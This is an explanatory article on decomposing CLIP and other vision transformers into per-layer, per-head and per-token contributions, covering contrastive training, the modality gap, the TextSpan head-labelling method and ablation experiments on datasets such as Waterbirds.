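# Decomposing CLIP and other multimodal transformers into layers, attention heads and tokens

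## How CLIP works and why its output can be split into parts

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. Training makes the two vectors more similar when the text belongs with the image and less similar when it doesn't. After training, comparing the vectors shows how well a text fits an image. Image search, classification and generation all use this.

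The numbers in the image vector have no labels, so the vector alone doesn't show how the network produced it. But the most widely studied versions of CLIP's image network are transformers, which build their output by addition. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this to write the image vector as a sum of many smaller vectors, each from one layer, one attention head in that layer and one location in the image. CLIP maps text into the same space as the image vector, so each smaller vector can be compared with text.

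### Learning from pairs

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used 400 million images with accompanying text, collected from the internet. The researchers searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. They first trained a network to predict each caption word by word, but it learned slowly because the text that accompanies images varies so much. They then switched to the easier task of predicting which text goes with which image, which made learning four times as efficient as a baseline that predicted the caption's words in no particular order.

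Training runs in batches of N pairs; for CLIP, N was 32,768. The image encoder produces vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the text encoder produces $y_1, \dots, y_N$, all rescaled to length one. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, −1 if they are opposite. A batch yields an N × N table of similarities, over a billion entries, in which only the N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs. For each image, the loss measures how far the true caption stands out from the other captions:

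$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

A second term swaps the roles of image and text, and training minimises the average of the two terms. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. CLIP learns τ during training, starting at 0.07 and ending at 0.01. At 0.01, a caption with a similarity 0.05 higher than another caption's gets about 150 times the probability.

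Every layer of the image encoder runs without input from the text encoder, and vice versa. The two are connected only through the joint space, the vector space that contains their final outputs.

CLIP can classify images without further training. A user puts each category name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the resulting sentences, and picks the one whose encoding is most similar to the image's. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, matching an older classifier (ResNet-50) trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. It did poorly at counting objects and at judging the distance to the nearest car. Using the template instead of bare category names raised accuracy by 1.3 points, which Radford and colleagues attribute to the training texts usually being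 full sentences rather than single words.

### Patches, tokens and the residual stream

Radford and colleagues built two kinds of image encoder, and the decomposition applies to one of them, the Vision Transformer. This encoder cuts the image into square patches. ViT-L/14, the model used in most of the experiments, has patches 14 pixels wide, so it divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The resulting vectors are tokens, the units a transformer works on. The transformer also processes a class token, which starts as the same learned vector for every image and whose final state becomes the image's representation.

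The text encoder is also a transformer, with 12 layers in its base size. Its tokens are short pieces of text, and each can use information only from the tokens before it. CLIP therefore takes the sentence's representation from a marker at the end, the only position that can use information from the whole sentence.

Inside either encoder, every token carries a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer changes it in two steps. An attention step moves information between tokens, and then an MLP, a small network of units called neurons, processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. Layers read from it and write to it, and what one layer writes stays put unless a later layer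 cancels it. If $Z^{l}$ holds all the tokens' vectors after layer l, then

$$\hat{Z}^{l} = Z^{l-1} + \text{Att}^{l}(Z^{l-1}), \qquad Z^{l} = \hat{Z}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l}).$$

### From a chain of layers to a sum

Substituting each of these equations into the next removes the chain. The final class token equals its starting value plus everything that any layer ever added to it. A matrix P then carries the class token into the joint space (from 1,024 coordinates to 768 in ViT-L/14), and because P is linear it acts on each addend separately. Gandelsman and colleagues arrive at

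$$M(I) = P[Z^{0}]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l} P[\text{Att}^{l}]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l} P[\text{MLP}^{l}]_{\text{cls}},$$

where M(I) is the vector of image I and "cls" marks the part that belongs to the class token.

Each attention term can be split further, into one term per head. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel (16 in ViT-L/14). The layer is usually described as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix, which hides that the heads act independently. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into blocks, one per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the products gives exactly the same output.

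A head's work also comes apart into two factors. Its attention weights fix how much the class token takes from each of the other tokens and from itself; they are positive and add up to one. Its value-output matrix fixes what the head writes, given what it reads. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, give the example of a patch showing an apple: the attention weights route information from that patch to the class token, and the value-output matrix determines that the information moved is redness. Putting the pieces together, the contribution of token i through head h of layer l is

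$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1},$$

with α the attention weight, $W_{VO}$ the value-output matrix and z the token's vector on entering the layer. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 tokens, which makes 98,688 such vectors for every image.

These terms can be summed in different ways. Summing over tokens for a fixed l and h gives one head's contribution. Summing over layers and heads for a fixed i gives the contribution of one patch position, and summing over tokens and heads for a fixed l gives that of a whole attention layer. The dot product with a text vector splits in the same way, so a caption's score is the sum of many small scores.

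By layer 20, the token at a given position has already taken in information from other patches through 19 rounds of attention. The index $i$ in $c_{i,l,h}$ therefore shows which position a head read from, but not exactly which pixels mattered.

One ingredient spoils the linearity. Before applying P, CLIP passes the class token through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean μ of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

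$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \cdot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since σ depends on the entire vector, no part can be normalised independently of the others. Gandelsman and colleagues run the image through the model, record μ and σ, and then treat them as constants. They absorb the scaling factor into P and divide the remaining constant vector equally among all the $c_{i,l,h}$. The sum stays exact for that image. The model also normalises the input to every attention and MLP step, so the z in the formula is the normalised token. This doesn't affect the sum, which uses only the outputs of those steps.

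Gentile and colleagues study a head's weights without running any images, so they have no μ or σ to record. They multiply the learned scale into the weights and remove from them the one direction that subtracting the mean always deletes. Dividing by σ changes a vector's length but not its direction, so they can ignore it.

### A worked example

Suppose the joint space has only two dimensions, "dog" and "beach", and the image shows a dog on a beach, with the dog in patch 1 and the sand in patch 2. The model has two heads, A and B. Everything else (the MLPs and the class token's starting value) together adds (0.1, 0.1).

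| | From patch 1 | From patch 2 | Head total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (0.6, 0) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.1) |
| Head B | (0, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.7) |
| Patch total | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.8, 0.8) |

Adding the remaining (0.1, 0.1) gives an image vector of (0.9, 0.9). Grouping the four vectors by row shows that head A mostly writes "dog" and head B mostly writes "beach". Grouping the same vectors by column shows that "dog" comes mainly from patch 1 and "beach" from patch 2.

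Suppose we replace head B's contribution with its average over many images, say (0.1, 0.2). The image vector becomes (0.9, 0.9) − (0.1, 0.7) + (0.1, 0.2) = (0.9, 0.4). If the text "dog" is at (1, 0) and the text "beach" is at (0, 1), the original image vector matched both equally, and the new one matches "dog" clearly better. Deleting head B's contribution would have given (0.8, 0.2), which also removes the average amount the head adds regardless of the image.

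The cosine similarity with "dog" has risen from 0.71 to 0.91, although the "dog" coordinate did not change, because the vector got shorter in the other direction. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the whole vector, so it does not split into parts as the dot product does. This does not affect the ranking of captions for a single image, since every caption's score is divided by the same length.

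### Direct and indirect effects

The sum counts only direct contributions, meaning what each component adds to the class token's final vector without passing through any later component. Much of a transformer's work affects the output indirectly, through later components. Suppose an early MLP in the toy model detects sand while processing patch 2 and writes the result into that patch's running vector. The sum leaves this out because it includes only additions to the class token. Later, head B reads the result from patch 2 and writes 0.6 under "beach". The sum attributes all of the 0.6 to head B, although head B would have written something else without the MLP. Gandelsman and colleagues list these indirect effects as a limitation of their analysis.

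*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University computer science site, makes this point more strongly. It argues that if you add a vector v to the residual stream at some layer of a language model, the final output does not simply change by v, or by any simple function of v, because every later layer receives a different input and responds non-linearly. The note adds that being able to write the output as a sum proves little, since you can do this for any layered network by giving the last layer a weight of one and all earlier layers a weight of zero.

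The objection is correct, and it limits what the equation for M(I) can establish on its own. The equation would hold exactly even if no head's output meant anything, so researchers have to test whether its terms are meaningful by removing them, labelling them and checking the labels against images. The objection matters most for predicting the effects of editing an early layer. It matters less for the last few attention layers, where Gandelsman and colleagues found most of the direct effect, because few later components remain to react to a change.

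### Three ways to test a component

Mean-ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs and measures how much worse the model does. This tests whether the result depends on what the component contributes about the particular input. Gandelsman and colleagues ablate terms of the sum without changing the rest of the computation, so their accuracy losses reflect only direct contributions.

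A probe is a simple classifier, often a single linear layer, trained to predict some property of the input from the vectors at one of the model's layers. If the probe succeeds, the property can be read from those vectors, but this does not show that the model uses it.

Causal tracing runs a model on two different inputs, copies an internal vector from one run into the other at a chosen layer and token, and records how the output changes. It locates the information that determines the output as that information moves through the model. Later layers process the copied vector, so the measured change includes indirect effects.

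### The modality gap

In CLIP's joint space, images and texts with the same meaning lie closer together than mismatched ones, but still not close. Labelling a component with text assumes that they are close. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) encoded 5,000 captioned photographs with CLIP and found all the images in one region and all the texts in another, a separation they named the modality gap. The centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart, in a space where every vector has length one.

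Liang and colleagues argue that the gap between CLIP's image and text vectors begins before training. A deep network's outputs fall within a narrow cone, even when its weights are random. In one such image network, pairs of output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Each random initialization produces a different cone, so the outputs of CLIP's two encoders start out apart. Training does not bring them together. When Liang and colleagues moved the trained image and text vectors towards each other, the contrastive loss went up at CLIP's low temperature.

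Later experiments cast doubt on the role of the starting point. Schrodi and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, found that a gap opened even when training began without one, and they attribute it to an imbalance of information between images and captions. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed the other suspected causes in an idealised set-up, still found a gap after training, and proposed the name "contrastive gap".

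Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, ran perhaps the cleanest test, using only images. They gave two image encoders with identical starting weights differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits and trained them contrastively, as in CLIP. At a temperature of 0.01, the centres of the two encoders' outputs drifted 0.75 apart, and a linear probe identified with 100% accuracy which encoder had produced a vector. At temperatures of about 0.09 and above, the distance was around 0.07 and the probe did little better than chance.

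The mathematics suggests why. Write $a_{ij}$ for the similarity of image i and text j. As the temperature approaches zero, the loss for image i approaches

$$\frac{\max_j a_{ij} - a_{ii}}{\tau},$$

which is zero when the true partner ranks first and very large when a wrong one leads by even a little. A network that cannot get every ranking right has a cheap way to limit the damage: squeeze all the similarities towards their average without changing their order. Geometrically, that packs one encoder's vectors into a tight cluster at a distance from the other's. Mager and colleagues then changed the loss so that some of the wrong answers came from the same modality, which removes the incentive. Fine-tuning CLIP with just 1% of such mixing left a gap of 0.12, against 0.88 with the ordinary loss. The share of images whose caption came up first stayed at 75.8%, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet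 was 54.0% instead of 51.9%. So CLIP's performance does not seem to need the gap.

In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove that if images and texts start as tight, separate clusters, training first flattens each cluster along the line between them. After that, provided that images and texts match up roughly one to one, training no longer moves the clusters along that line, so the offset remains. This is compatible with the digit experiment, since separate starting clusters may be enough to leave a gap even though the experiment shows that they aren't necessary. The digit experiment used a tiny network, though, and how much each mechanism contributed to the gap in the original CLIP remains open.

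The gap between image and text vectors makes it harder to label images with text. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) wanted to write image vectors as positive mixtures of word vectors, such as some "coffee" plus some "silver". They found that image vectors resemble other image vectors and text vectors resemble other text vectors, but similarities between images and texts are close to zero, and no positive mixture of words can correct for this. They therefore subtracted the average image vector from every image vector and the average concept vector from every concept vector, then rescaled the results to length one. Gentile and colleagues do the same before they attach words to directions inside an attention head.

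The gap can also change which text scores highest for an image. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) tested CLIP and a similar Google model, SigLIP, on several datasets and found that a single direction v accounts for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text centres. The score of image x with text t therefore contains a term (x·v)(t·v), and t·v differs between texts. When they subtracted the images' average offset along v, 27% of the predicted classes changed and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%. Subtracting the full average of each modality instead raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

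The same algebra holds for a single head or patch. The average image vector is the sum of the components' averages, so the offset is spread over the components too. A component with a large share of the offset will score well with any text in the right position along v, whatever the picture shows. TextSpan, the algorithm Gandelsman and colleagues use to label heads, avoids part of this problem by ranking texts by how a head's output varies from image to image, which cancels the constant part. A raw similarity between one component and one caption still includes the constant part.

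## What the attention heads of CLIP's image encoder contribute

In the paper that introduced the decomposition of CLIP's image vector into a sum, Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter and whether any of them means something on its own. They measured how much the output depends on each kind of layer, labelled the heads in the important layers with text, and then removed heads to see whether the labels predicted the effect of removing them. They used the base, large and huge image encoders (ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14) from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP with its own training data.

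### Most of the direct effect comes from four layers

Gandelsman and colleagues first replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs at once with their averages over ImageNet's validation images, then classified those images zero-shot. Accuracy fell by one to three percentage points.

| Encoder | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with all MLPs averaged (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 3.18 |
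| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 1.13 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 1.65 |

They then did the same to the attention layers, starting with the first and progressively adding later ones. Averaging all but the last four hardly changed accuracy, but averaging those as well made it collapse. In ViT-L/14, the last four layers contain 64 of the 384 heads.

These losses cover direct contributions only. The late heads still read tokens that the MLPs and every earlier attention layer have processed.

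Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, ran the ablation in the opposite direction, starting from the last layer. CLIP's accuracy fell to zero after only the last few layers were ablated, which fits the earlier result. The same happened with DINOv2, an image encoder that learns without labels or captions. Encoders trained on ImageNet itself lost accuracy gradually and reached zero only after more than half of their layers were ablated. Balasubramanian and colleagues infer that these encoders store the features needed for ImageNet redundantly, across many layers. The concentration in a few late layers is therefore not a general property of vision transformers.

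*TraceCLIP* (2026) tested whether each patch's vector in the final layer of ViT-B/16 matches text about that part of the picture. The attention step's output scored 35.7 on this measure of region accuracy, and the MLP's output scored 0.4.

### How TextSpan labels a head

For each image, a head in ViT-L/14 contributes one vector with 768 coordinates. How these vectors vary over thousands of images shows what the head distinguishes. TextSpan describes this variation using only the directions of text embeddings, so each direction has a text description. Principal component analysis would find the directions of greatest variation, but without descriptions.

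Let $c_1, \dots, c_K$ be the head's contributions for K images and $c_{\text{avg}}$ their average. The variance that a set of texts $\mathcal{T}$ explains is

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}})\right\rVert^2,$$

where $\text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that some combination of the texts' vectors can express. The aim is to find the m texts with the highest V. Trying every combination would take far too long, so TextSpan picks one text at a time:

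1. Encode all candidate texts with CLIP's text encoder. Remove from each text vector any part that lies outside the space the head's outputs occupy.
2. Take the dot product of every text with every output. Each text now has K numbers. Pick the text whose numbers have the highest variance.
3. Subtract from every output, and from every candidate text, the part that lies along the chosen text's direction.
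4. Go back to step 2 until there are m texts.

Suppose a head outputs (2, 0), (−2, 1) and (0, −1) for three images, and there are three candidate texts. The outputs average (0, 0), so they are already centred, and their total variance is (4 + 5 + 1)/3 = 3.33.

| Text | Vector | Variance, round 1 | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 2.67 | 0 |
| "round" | (0, 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
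| "red and round" | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.00 | 0.33 |

TextSpan first picks "red", which explains 80% of the variance (2.67 of 3.33). Subtracting that direction reduces the outputs to (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and "red and round" to (0, 0.71). This remainder points the same way as "round" but is shorter, so its dot products with the outputs vary less. TextSpan therefore picks "round" second, and the two texts together explain all of the variance.

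If the list had not included "round", TextSpan would have picked "red and round" second, even though the direction it labels would have nothing to do with red. Later labels can mislead because the algorithm prints the whole text but uses only the part of its vector that remains after the earlier directions are removed. Variance also ignores sign, so the image at (−2, 1) counts towards "red" as much as the image at (2, 0), although the first image's output points away from "red". A label therefore names a direction along which the head's output varies, and a strong output doesn't always mean that the named thing is in the picture.

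### The labels

Gandelsman and colleagues generated the candidate texts by asking ChatGPT for short, general descriptions of images. When they saw useful patterns in the results, such as colours or letters, they asked for more of the same kind. This gave them 3,498 descriptions. TextSpan chose up to 60 of these for each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14.

A test of whether the chosen texts cover what the model uses replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto that head's texts, and replaced everything else, including the MLPs and the first 20 attention layers, with its average. With 60 texts per head, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model.

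That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because ViT-L/14 divides its 1,024 coordinates among 16 heads. Each head can therefore write in only about 64 independent directions, and 60 well-chosen directions of almost any kind would cover most of them. The comparison between candidate lists is better evidence. At every size from 10 to 60 texts per head, ChatGPT's descriptions gave higher accuracy than equally long lists of common English words or random vectors. A fourth list, of 28,767 descriptions that ChatGPT had written for ImageNet's categories, gave even higher accuracy with few texts per head and about the same accuracy with 60.

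Some heads' top texts have an obvious theme. The table below numbers the layers from zero, so the last four are layers 20 to 23.

| Head | Theme | Some of its top five texts |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shape | "An oval", "An isosceles triangle" |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "Image with a red color", "A charcoal gray color" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
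| Layer 21, head 11 | Location | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter T" |
| Layer 21, head 6 | None | "Urban street fashion", "thrilling motorsport race" |

The texts that describe the counting head share a clear theme, but they mention both groups of people and written numbers, so the head might respond to quantities, to numerals or to both.

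Gandelsman and colleagues also used single heads to search for images, taking the dot product between a head's contribution to a query image and its contribution to every other image. For one query, the colour head returned black-and-white objects, while the counting head returned pictures of two objects. These are selected examples, so they show that a label can fit well but not how often it does. A 2025 analysis by Basile and colleagues, mentioned in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), also found letter heads in late layers.

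### Removing the location heads

If the labels are right, removing the heads for a property should make CLIP rely less on that property. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built in 2019 by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and a model that relies on the background misclassifies waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

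The researchers used the TextSpan labels to pick out by hand every head that seemed to relate to geography or the type of place, then mean-ablated those heads' direct contributions. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result.

| Encoder | Unchanged (%) | Best of five random removals (%) | Location heads removed (%) | Gain from removing location heads (points) |
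|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 11.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 25.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 6.1 |

The results for ViT-L/14 were as expected from the labels. Accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for landbirds on water and from 66.2% to 77.8% for waterbirds on land. For the two groups with matching backgrounds, accuracy changed by one percentage point or less.

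For ViT-H/14, removing the location heads raised accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, only from 37.2% to 43.3%. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose much more, from 71.0% to 87.9%. Accuracy on waterbirds on water was already low, at 69.8%, and fell to 62.3%. The model seems to predict "landbird" too often whatever the background, and removing information about the background can't correct that.

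The random removals raised ViT-L/14's score by ten points. This control is generous because it takes the best of five, but removing heads can also help for reasons unrelated to their labels. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) weakened each of the 144 heads of a Chinese version of CLIP in turn, by cutting its attention to image patches to a tenth and rescaling the weights. Weakening the single most harmful head raised average recall in an image search from 79.9% to 81.1%. Weakening all the individually harmful heads together raised it to 82.5%, and also helped on separate test images (81.1% to 82.6%). So a better score after removing a head is weak evidence that its label is right, unless the gain clearly exceeds the gain from removing other heads. It did on ViT-L/14, by 15 points, but the margin on ViT-B/16 was only five points.

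Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, repeated the experiment with TextSpan labels. Worst-group accuracy again rose on all three encoders, from 49.7% to 62.3% on ViT-B/16, from 44.5% to 61.8% on ViT-L/14 and from 50.3% to 58.7% on ViT-H/14. Compared with the results of Gandelsman and colleagues, the gain was smaller on ViT-L/14 and slightly larger on the other two. The starting values also differ, most of all for ViT-H/14, so the two set-ups can't have been identical.

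Yeo and colleagues object that people have to interpret the texts by hand and may disagree about what they mean. Their own method finds heads without text. Among images in which bird and background don't match, it looks for heads that influence the score more when CLIP gets the bird wrong than when it gets it right. Mean-ablating these heads gave 62.5%, 51.8% and 60.5% on the three encoders, which is about the same as TextSpan on the smallest and largest, and ten points worse on ViT-L/14. Their full method reached 71% to 75%, mainly because it also strengthens the heads that help identify the bird.

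Yeo and colleagues then had CLIP classify the background instead of the bird. Removing the heads they had found through CLIP's mistakes hurt performance much less than removing the heads that contributed most to this task. They conclude that some heads link a bird to its usual background, while others represent the background itself. TextSpan assigns texts about places to both kinds of head, so its labels don't distinguish them.

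Removing the location heads did not help on ordinary photographs. Yeo and colleagues also used CounterAnimal, a collection of animal photographs with a difficult subset of animals in unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories. TextSpan-based removal lowered accuracy on the difficult photographs for every encoder, for example from 66.1% to 62.5% on ViT-L/14. The removed heads may carry information that CLIP needs to choose among a thousand categories, whereas Waterbirds has only two possible answers and backgrounds that are irrelevant by construction.

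The gain on Waterbirds also does not depend on working with heads. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) divided the final image vector into learned concepts, removed those that described backgrounds, and reported a 22.6% improvement in worst-group accuracy, about as much as Gandelsman and colleagues gained on ViT-L/14. Information about the background is evidently easy to separate from information about the bird.

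### How many heads have a single role?

Gandelsman and colleagues state that not every head captures a single property. They suggest that a head may have no coherent role, that the list of candidate descriptions may lack the right one, or that several heads may have a role only in combination.

Two later studies tried to count how many heads in the last four layers of the same six CLIP models have a clear role. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), including Gandelsman, had ChatGPT name the property shared by each head's top five TextSpan texts, then checked by hand how many of the five fit that name. At least three did for 56.2% of the heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, but for only 16.6% in its ViT-B/16.

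Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, left the checking to three language models and counted a text only if all three judged that it fit. By this stricter-sounding rule, all five texts fit in 32.8% of the heads of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, the highest share among the six models, and in 16.7% of the heads of OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the lowest. But the share of heads with at least three fitting texts came out far higher than in the earlier count:

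| OpenCLIP encoder | At least three of five texts fit, checked by hand (2024) | At least three of five texts fit, checked by language models (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 16.6% | 77.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 56.2% | 84.4% |

The encoders and the labelling algorithm were the same, so most of the difference must come from how the researchers named the properties and judged the fit. One author checked 100 texts from each of three models, and these judgments mostly matched those of the language models, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) above 0.8. But the check started from the names ChatGPT had already given, and some of those are so broad that almost any text would fit. The heads with a perfect score include several that ChatGPT named "Descriptions", "Subjects" or "Visual". Whether a third or a sixth of the heads have a clear role therefore depends a good deal on what counts as a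 role.

A head with a single role may share that role with other heads. Of the 16 heads with perfect scores in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, nine are named "Locations".

Removing heads gives firmer evidence than counting labels. Madasu, Lal and Howard switched off the heads with perfect scores by setting their attention weights to zero. Unlike the ablations of Gandelsman and colleagues, this also changes what later layers receive. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, fell from 68.2% to 51.7%. Switching off the heads with the lowest scores reduced accuracy by only three points, but that comparison isn't fair because there were only 4 of them, against 10 with perfect scores. The researchers therefore also compared the heads with perfect scores to an equal number drawn at random from the rest, averaging over five draws. Removing the random heads reduced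 accuracy much less. In the larger ViT-L/14 models, the difference between consistent and random heads was smaller.

The most direct test of the labels used the task of naming the country where a photograph was taken. Switching off the consistent location heads of ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy from 22.81% to 14.09%, while switching off heads for unrelated properties had little effect. In ViT-L/14, switching off the object heads lowered object recognition accuracy only from 92.1% to 91.25%, presumably because other heads carry much of the same information.

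Other researchers no longer assume that each head has a single role. *DeAR* (2026), a method for adapting CLIP to new tasks, grouped the texts that TextSpan gives for the heads of ViT-B/16 by meaning and found 12 groups, including location, animals, photographic style and emotion. It scores each head by how widely its texts spread over the groups and sorts the heads into specialists, generalists and a mixed class in between. Its examples of specialists, for colour, shape, texture, objects and location, are all in the last two layers.

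### Encoders that have no text encoder

Many image encoders are trained without captions, so they don't share a space with a text encoder. Balasubramanian and colleagues extended the method to five of these: DeiT, Swin and MaxViT, which learn from ImageNet's labels, and DINO and DINOv2, which learn from images alone. Swin and MaxViT also restrict each attention step to part of the image and merge or pool patches between layers, so the simple formula for CLIP's sum doesn't apply to them.

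Balasubramanian and colleagues wrote a program to avoid deriving a new formula for each design. It works backwards from the output through the network's recorded calculations. At an addition, the program follows both branches. At a matrix multiplication, it can apply the matrix to each part separately because the operation is linear. Where a layer concatenates its heads' outputs, it treats the result as a sum of vectors, one per head, with zeros in the other heads' positions. It stops when it reaches a non-linear step or the input of a component. This produces a list of direct contributions that add up to the network's output.

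These contributions lie in the network's own space, which has no text vectors to compare them with. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore trained a linear map $f_i$ for each component $i$, so that the mapped contributions add up to approximately CLIP's vector for the same image. Unrestricted maps could achieve this by distorting the components. For example, if a head responds mostly to shape and slightly to texture, its map might enlarge the texture part, and the text label would then reflect that distortion rather than what the head mainly responds to.

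To rule this out, they required that a map never reverse the order of two vectors by length, whether the vectors come from the same component or from different ones. This leaves very few possible maps. If two vectors are equally long, the requirement applies in both directions, so their images must also be equally long. Each map must then stretch every vector by the same factor, and the factor must be the same for all components. The only linear maps that do this are rotations and reflections, combined with one common change of scale. The training loss encourages such maps without enforcing them exactly:

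$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\right] + \lambda\sum_i \left\lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I\right\rVert_F$$

The first term is small when the sum of the mapped contributions points in the same direction as CLIP's vector $z_{\text{CLIP}}$. The second term, weighted by λ, is zero when every $f_i$ is orthogonal, meaning a pure rotation or reflection.

Balasubramanian and colleagues could check the labels for DeiT because its classifier contains a vector for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They ran TextSpan twice on every component, first with these vectors in DeiT's own space and then, after mapping, with CLIP's vectors for the category names. On average, only 18.5% of the top ten labels agreed. The figure was 15.5% with no penalty on distortion and 8% with one shared map for all components.

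Two random lists of ten categories would share about 1% of their labels, so the maps preserve some information, but more than four out of five labels changed. For one component, DeiT's own labels were all furniture and interiors, such as "wardrobe", "bathtub" and "dining table". After mapping, the list kept "bathtub" and "dining table" and gained "filing cabinet", but it also gained "red wolf" and "Norwich Terrier". A reader who saw only the mapped list would have trouble naming the component's role.

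Partly for this reason, Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced labels with scores. To score a component for "pattern", they take example texts such as "striped pattern" and "spotted pattern" and use the directions of these texts in CLIP's space. For each of many images, they project both the component's mapped contribution and the whole mapped image vector onto each direction. The score is the correlation between the two projections across images, averaged over the directions, so it is high when they rise and fall together. A component can score well for several features, including ones for which many other components also score well.

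They compared the resulting rankings with those from a second measure, which is how closely a component's similarity to a text follows CLIP's own similarity between image and text. When they ranked components for a given feature, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.68 to 0.85, depending on the encoder. When they ranked features for a given component, it was 0.53 to 0.72. The scores are thus more reliable for finding which components deal with a given feature, such as colour, than for working out what a given component does.

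The scores showed that many components carried the same feature in all the encoders, especially those trained on ImageNet. In Swin and MaxViT, no single component responded strongly to any feature, although groups of components did. The groups were specialised enough to be useful. Given a picture of a leopard-print handbag, the components with the highest scores for "pattern" retrieved leopards, while those for "fabric" retrieved other glossy bags. The mapping to CLIP helped to choose the components, but it can't have created their specialisation, because the search compared vectors in the encoder's own space.

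Balasubramanian and colleagues also repeated the Waterbirds result by ablating groups of components. They rebuilt the dataset without backgrounds that already contained birds, then mean-ablated the ten components in each encoder that scored high for location and comparatively low for birds. Worst-group accuracy rose in all six encoders.

| Encoder | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 50.7 | 74.4 |
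| DeiT | 73.3 | 81.5 |
| DINO | 80.0 | 91.1 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 | 97.8 |
| Swin | 83.4 | 87.1 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 | 81.4 |

CLIP gained 24 points, about twice as much as Gandelsman and colleagues achieved with hand-picked heads on an encoder of the same size. The dataset was slightly different, but the result suggests that scoring heads can identify relevant ones that someone reading their labels would miss. However, CLIP's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 81.4% on waterbirds on water and from 94.8% to 85.7% on landbirds on land, because the background had been helping it classify those images.

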